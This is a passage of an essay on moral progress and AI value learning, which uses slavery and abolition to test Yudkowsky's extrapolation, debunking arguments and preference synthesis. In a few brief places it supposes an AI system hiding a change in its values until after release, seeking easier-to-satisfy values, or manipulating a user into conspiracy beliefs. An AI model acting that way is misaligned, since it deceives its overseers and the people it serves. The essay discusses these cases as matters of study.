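Yudkowsky's later thought experiment, *Archimedes's Chronophone*, makes a similar point about the past. The Greek mathematician Archimedes invents a telephone that lets people in the present speak to him, but it transmits the way of thinking behind a message instead of the words. If someone recommends votes for women because their own culture considers this wise, Archimedes hears a recommendation to install a virtuous tyrant, because that is what his culture considered wise.

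Even if the speaker gives a careful philosophical argument, Archimedes hears equally careful reasons for giving privileges to wealthy male landowners, because the speaker was looking for reasons that would lead a neutral listener to the views of the speaker's own time. Likewise, if someone condemns slavery only because everyone they know does, Archimedes hears an endorsement of slavery.

The thought experiment shows why modern arguments against slavery don't explain how anyone came to oppose it. A person who sets out to find such arguments already opposes slavery, so whoever first turned against it must have been doing something else. On the similar question of how people arrived at scientific method, *Archimedes's Chronophone* suggests that some of them doubted their culture's way of settling questions, and that such doubt has to be genuine to get through to Archimedes.

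Its follow-up, *Chronophone Motivations* (2007), explains that the aim is to find ways of thinking worth following when nobody knows where they will lead. If a simple way of thinking could have started a moral revolution in Archimedes' Syracuse, people could use it to start one today.

We can apply the same test to methods of training AI. A chatbot trained on majority preferences today will condemn slavery, but one trained the same way in Syracuse would have accepted it. The modern chatbot is right about slavery only because of when the developers collected their data. Giving annotators accurate information before asking for their preferences might have worked a little better, even in Syracuse.

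This test is hard to apply because one belief can come from several methods at once. A student who reads a slave's memoir at school and concludes that slavery is wrong has listened to a victim, but she has also accepted what her teacher wanted her to think. Archimedes hears something useful if her method is "listen to victims", but a defence of slavery if it is "believe your teachers". One reader of *Archimedes's Chronophone* objected on similar grounds that there is no unique way to match present ideas with past ones.

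We already know which answer about slavery we want, so we might also be tempted to cheat by adjusting a method until it condemns slavery in Syracuse. The chronophone wouldn't transmit a method chosen this way, and we would have little reason to trust such a method on questions we haven't answered yet, such as what people owe to insects.

### Different routes to a better self

Even a method that nobody has rigged can give more than one answer. Imagine a planter's son in 1780 who feels pity when he sees an overseer whip a slave. He is ashamed of his pity because he thinks a man in his position should be firm. He also knows little about how slaves live.

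Suppose we start by making him more the person he wishes he were. His pity fades, and later learning what slaves go through doesn't trouble him. If we instead give him the facts first, his pity may grow until he no longer wants to be firm, and he may end up opposing slavery. Both versions of him know everything relevant and have become the person they wanted to be, but they disagree about slavery.

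Fred's ideals were better than his feelings, and the reverse is true of the planter's son. An instruction to make people more like their ideals applies equally to both men. We trust Fred's ideals and distrust the son's because we already think murder and slavery are wrong.

Yudkowsky tries to leave such choices to the people concerned, by extrapolating their wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated. The planter's son would then choose the order himself. But he might choose firmness first as he is now and facts first if he were better informed, so we would still have to decide which version of him should choose.

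Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard, though they might also all lead to the same one. Different results don't worry him much as long as the outcome is a nice place to live, but the two versions of the planter's son could disagree about whether it is.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Joe Carlsmith, 2021) argues that people can't keep trying forever to match the self they would become in ideal conditions. They have to take part in creating themselves, often here and now. This seems right for the planter's son. He can't find out whether to trust his pity by asking what his ideal self would say, because which ideal self he has depends on whether he trusts his pity.

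Idealised reflection can still expose many errors. For example, any way of reflecting that included the facts would lead us to reject the claim that slaves were content. If every reasonable way of reflecting led to the same verdict on slavery, it wouldn't matter much which one we chose. But when different ways lead to different verdicts, we need a further value to decide which of them leads to an improvement.

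### Reflection can drift too

Reflection takes many steps, and a person can go wrong at any of them. Suppose it involves 100 changes of mind, each with an independent 1% chance of introducing a mistake that the person will never notice. The chance of avoiding all such mistakes is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so even a very careful thinker would probably end up with at least one permanent error.

Yudkowsky proposes a partial safeguard against this. His AI would consider the different ways a person's thinking might develop. He calls the variation among them "spread". Random mistakes would usually differ from one possible future to another, so they would increase the spread. If the spread became too great, the AI would stop and ask its programmers, or shut down, rather than guess.

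The safeguard wouldn't catch a bias that pushed every possible future in the same direction. People often accept an argument that excuses them more readily than one that accuses them, so a thousand simulated planters might reflect for a century and all arrive at more sophisticated versions of the same excuse. The AI would find strong agreement and might treat it as a discovery, when it was actually the result of directed drift within the simulation.

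People may also be unable to judge the result. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once that he wanted box B, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would find his extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

The AI would treat such distant wishes mainly as warnings. Suppose there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying existing cheesecakes. This caution is sensible, but a moral reform can involve both preventing some things and promoting others. Abolition both stopped people from buying and selling slaves and required a new system of labour.

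He writes that extrapolation seeks out the light in human nature, but adds, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." That doubt is hard to express if the right answer simply is whatever a person would reach by reflecting. Egan raises a similar objection to Blackburn's account, that it leaves no room for fundamental mistakes of one's own.

### When an argument undermines a system's values

A single argument can sometimes change values faster than years of ordinary reflection. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) compare evolutionary debunking arguments, such as Street's, to learning that someone has given you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you would have lost your justification for it. In these arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it favoured useful values whether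 or not they were correct.

Some of these arguments challenge all moral values, and others only a few. One is that people favour their own species because of the same tribal tendencies that make them favour their own group. Suppose an AI system trained on human values comes across this argument and starts giving more weight to animal suffering. Its developers could describe the change as a correction or as a failure of alignment.

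Dale and Saad think a well-aligned system would probably have to respond to some of these arguments. People may want their values to reflect the best available evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. If so, a system that ignored the evidence wouldn't be doing what they wanted.

This applies even if moral truth depends on people's attitudes. Suppose a moral claim is true for someone if they would still accept it after reflecting with full information. A person who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up this belief on learning how it evolved, in which case the belief would be false by their own standards.

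But a system that accepts one debunking argument may extend it to other values. Having given up favouritism towards humans, it might notice that people's special concern for friends and family also has tribal origins, and abandon that too. Dale and Saad suggest that the system could lose a justified value this way. To avoid this, it would need to know which values should be kept, and it can't learn that from the debunking argument.

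Developers could try to keep such arguments out of the training data, but a capable system would probably come across them after its release, when its response could do real harm. Developers could instead train the system on examples of good responses, but experts disagree about what a good response is. A system whose values had already changed might also hide the change until after its release. Or it might look for arguments that would give it values that were easier to satisfy.

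Dale and Saad therefore think a system should change its values too little rather than too much. A bad response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a good one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They also want human overseers to be able to correct the system's mistakes.

To put this into practice, they suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. As a small test, researchers could have three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. They would show all three models fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of an accident of evolution. The models would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that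 the victim was imaginary. If the killing required a unanimous vote, one sensible member could prevent it.

This caution seems reasonable for a powerful new technology, but it also makes existing mistakes harder to correct. If abolition had required a unanimous vote in the British Parliament, members with plantations could have blocked it indefinitely. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach suits only situations where waiting is safer than acting. They give driving on a highway as an exception, and slavery was also an exception, at least for the slaves.

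### How much should a moral truth count?

Stuart Armstrong's alternative is for an AI to combine a person's present preferences into a consistent whole. These include meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences, such as the planter's son's wish to feel less pity. The AI wouldn't have to predict what the son would think after a century of reflection, but it would also be less likely to discover that he was wrong.

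Wei Dai raised the fear that an AI might faithfully learn racism. Armstrong replied that Dai could work out what evidence would convince him of moral realism, and that the AI could include a strong preference to follow the true morality if that evidence appeared. Armstrong thought this preference would have a large but not decisive influence, because he was sure that Dai cared a great deal about moral truth, though not absurdly more than about everything else.

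Suppose the AI gives a weight of 40 to a person's desire to follow the true morality, and a total weight of 60 to other preferences that happen to support an unjust practice. The AI would then support the practice even after learning that it was wrong. Armstrong said that someone who wanted moral truth to always override other preferences would have to build that priority into the way the AI combines them.

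Many realists would find this result unacceptable, since they don't think the wrongness of slavery should be weighed against a taste for cheap sugar. Armstrong was instead puzzled about how a morality could be true and still fail to convince people. People often assume that a true morality would eventually convince everyone, in which case their preferences would move towards it anyway. A realist could reply that a consistent Caligula would remain unconvinced and still be wrong, but then an AI couldn't learn the moral truth by synthesising Caligula's preferences.

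Dai also objects more generally to treating moral change as a matter of people's preferences about how their values develop. He points out that mathematicians want true beliefs, and their preferences about how their beliefs should change are just their best guesses about how to get them. He thinks it is too early to rule out that morality is like this. If it is, an AI that follows people's preferences about moral change will also copy their mistakes about how to find moral truth.

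### Progress towards a fixed goal

We could avoid the problem of choosing an idealisation by fixing the moral goal in advance and measuring how well people pursue it. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, do this mathematically. They start with a formula for the true moral value of each course of action. Nobody with limited time and computing power can apply it perfectly, so people consider some of those affected in more detail than others and look only so far ahead. Their regret is

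regret = value of the best action − value of the chosen action

Moral progress means lowering the average regret without using more resources.

One example concerns a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. The site can penalise the extremists alone or the connector as well. These are the scores for each choice, where higher is better:

| How far ahead the site looks | Penalise extremists only | Penalise the connector too |
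|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| 10 steps | −0.58 | −0.72 |
| No limit | −0.63 | −0.96 |

A site that looks only two steps ahead will also penalise the connector, because the backlash comes later than that. The site's regret is the difference between the scores in the bottom row, about 0.32.

This definition makes moral improvement measurable and suggests a theory of error. Kanwal and colleagues point out that people may neglect distant strangers because they can't think carefully about everyone, even if there is nothing wrong with their values. That could explain why a Londoner never wondered where his sugar came from, but it doesn't explain well the behaviour of a planter, who had to think about his slaves every day.

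Kanwal and colleagues' definition would work just as well with a bad goal, and they don't argue for any particular one. Suppose the formula counted only the welfare of free people. A planter who found a way to make his slaves work harder without provoking a revolt would lower his regret, and this would count as moral progress. If the formula also counted the slaves' welfare, the same change would probably be a step backwards. Planters and abolitionists disagreed about which formula was right.

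### Who has to approve of the change?

Even without an agreed goal, we could set conditions on how values may change. An obvious condition is that the person should approve of the change, but they may judge it differently before and after.

Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks interracial marriage would disgust most of them, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He considers letting an especially tolerant person, a "Last Judge", look at the future an AI would bring about and accept or reject it, but even a tolerant judge from 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000.

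The later self's approval is too easy to obtain. Bob, the man whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist in the example by Carroll and colleagues, was happy with the result. So was the planter who hated the first account of slavery he read but came to value the rest. Here is how their changes compare:

| Condition | The planter | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self approves of the result | No | No |
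| The later self approves of the result | Yes | Yes |
| The claims that changed his mind survive checking | Yes | No |
| The earlier self would have approved of the method | Possibly | Probably not |

Approval of the result doesn't distinguish the two men, and requiring both the earlier and the later self to approve would rule out both changes. Asking whether anyone manipulated them works better, if manipulation means influence that would succeed just as well with false claims. But this helps only when a change depends on claims that people can check. If the planter's son stops admiring firmness, the change may not depend on any factual claim.

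Protecting people from manipulation can also cut them off from what they need to learn. Paul Christiano has described an extreme safeguard in which a person reflects in isolation and takes control of their resources only when they have matured. Isolation would protect the planter from propaganda, but it would also keep him from hearing from anyone who had escaped slavery.

It seems more promising to ask the earlier self to approve a method before anyone knows the result. Christensen's diner could decide, before she saw the bill, to trust careful checking. A planter might likewise agree that a fair inquiry should hear witnesses from both sides, since he would want this in a dispute over his own land. He would then need a reason to exclude slaves from an inquiry into slavery. If he said that slaves' evidence didn't count, the disagreement would at least be explicit.

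Another condition is that people can reverse the change. Yudkowsky argues from this that an AI should start from humanity's combined wishes rather than grant each person a separate wish. Humanity could later choose to switch to individual wishes, but individuals acting separately couldn't switch back.

Being able to reverse a change limits the damage if it was a mistake, but doesn't show whether it was, because people can reverse improvements too. Even the option of reversing a change can be harmful. Abolitionists wanted to end slavery permanently, and freed people would have been much less secure if legislatures had kept the power to enslave them again. A society can let people argue that abolition was a mistake while still banning slavery.
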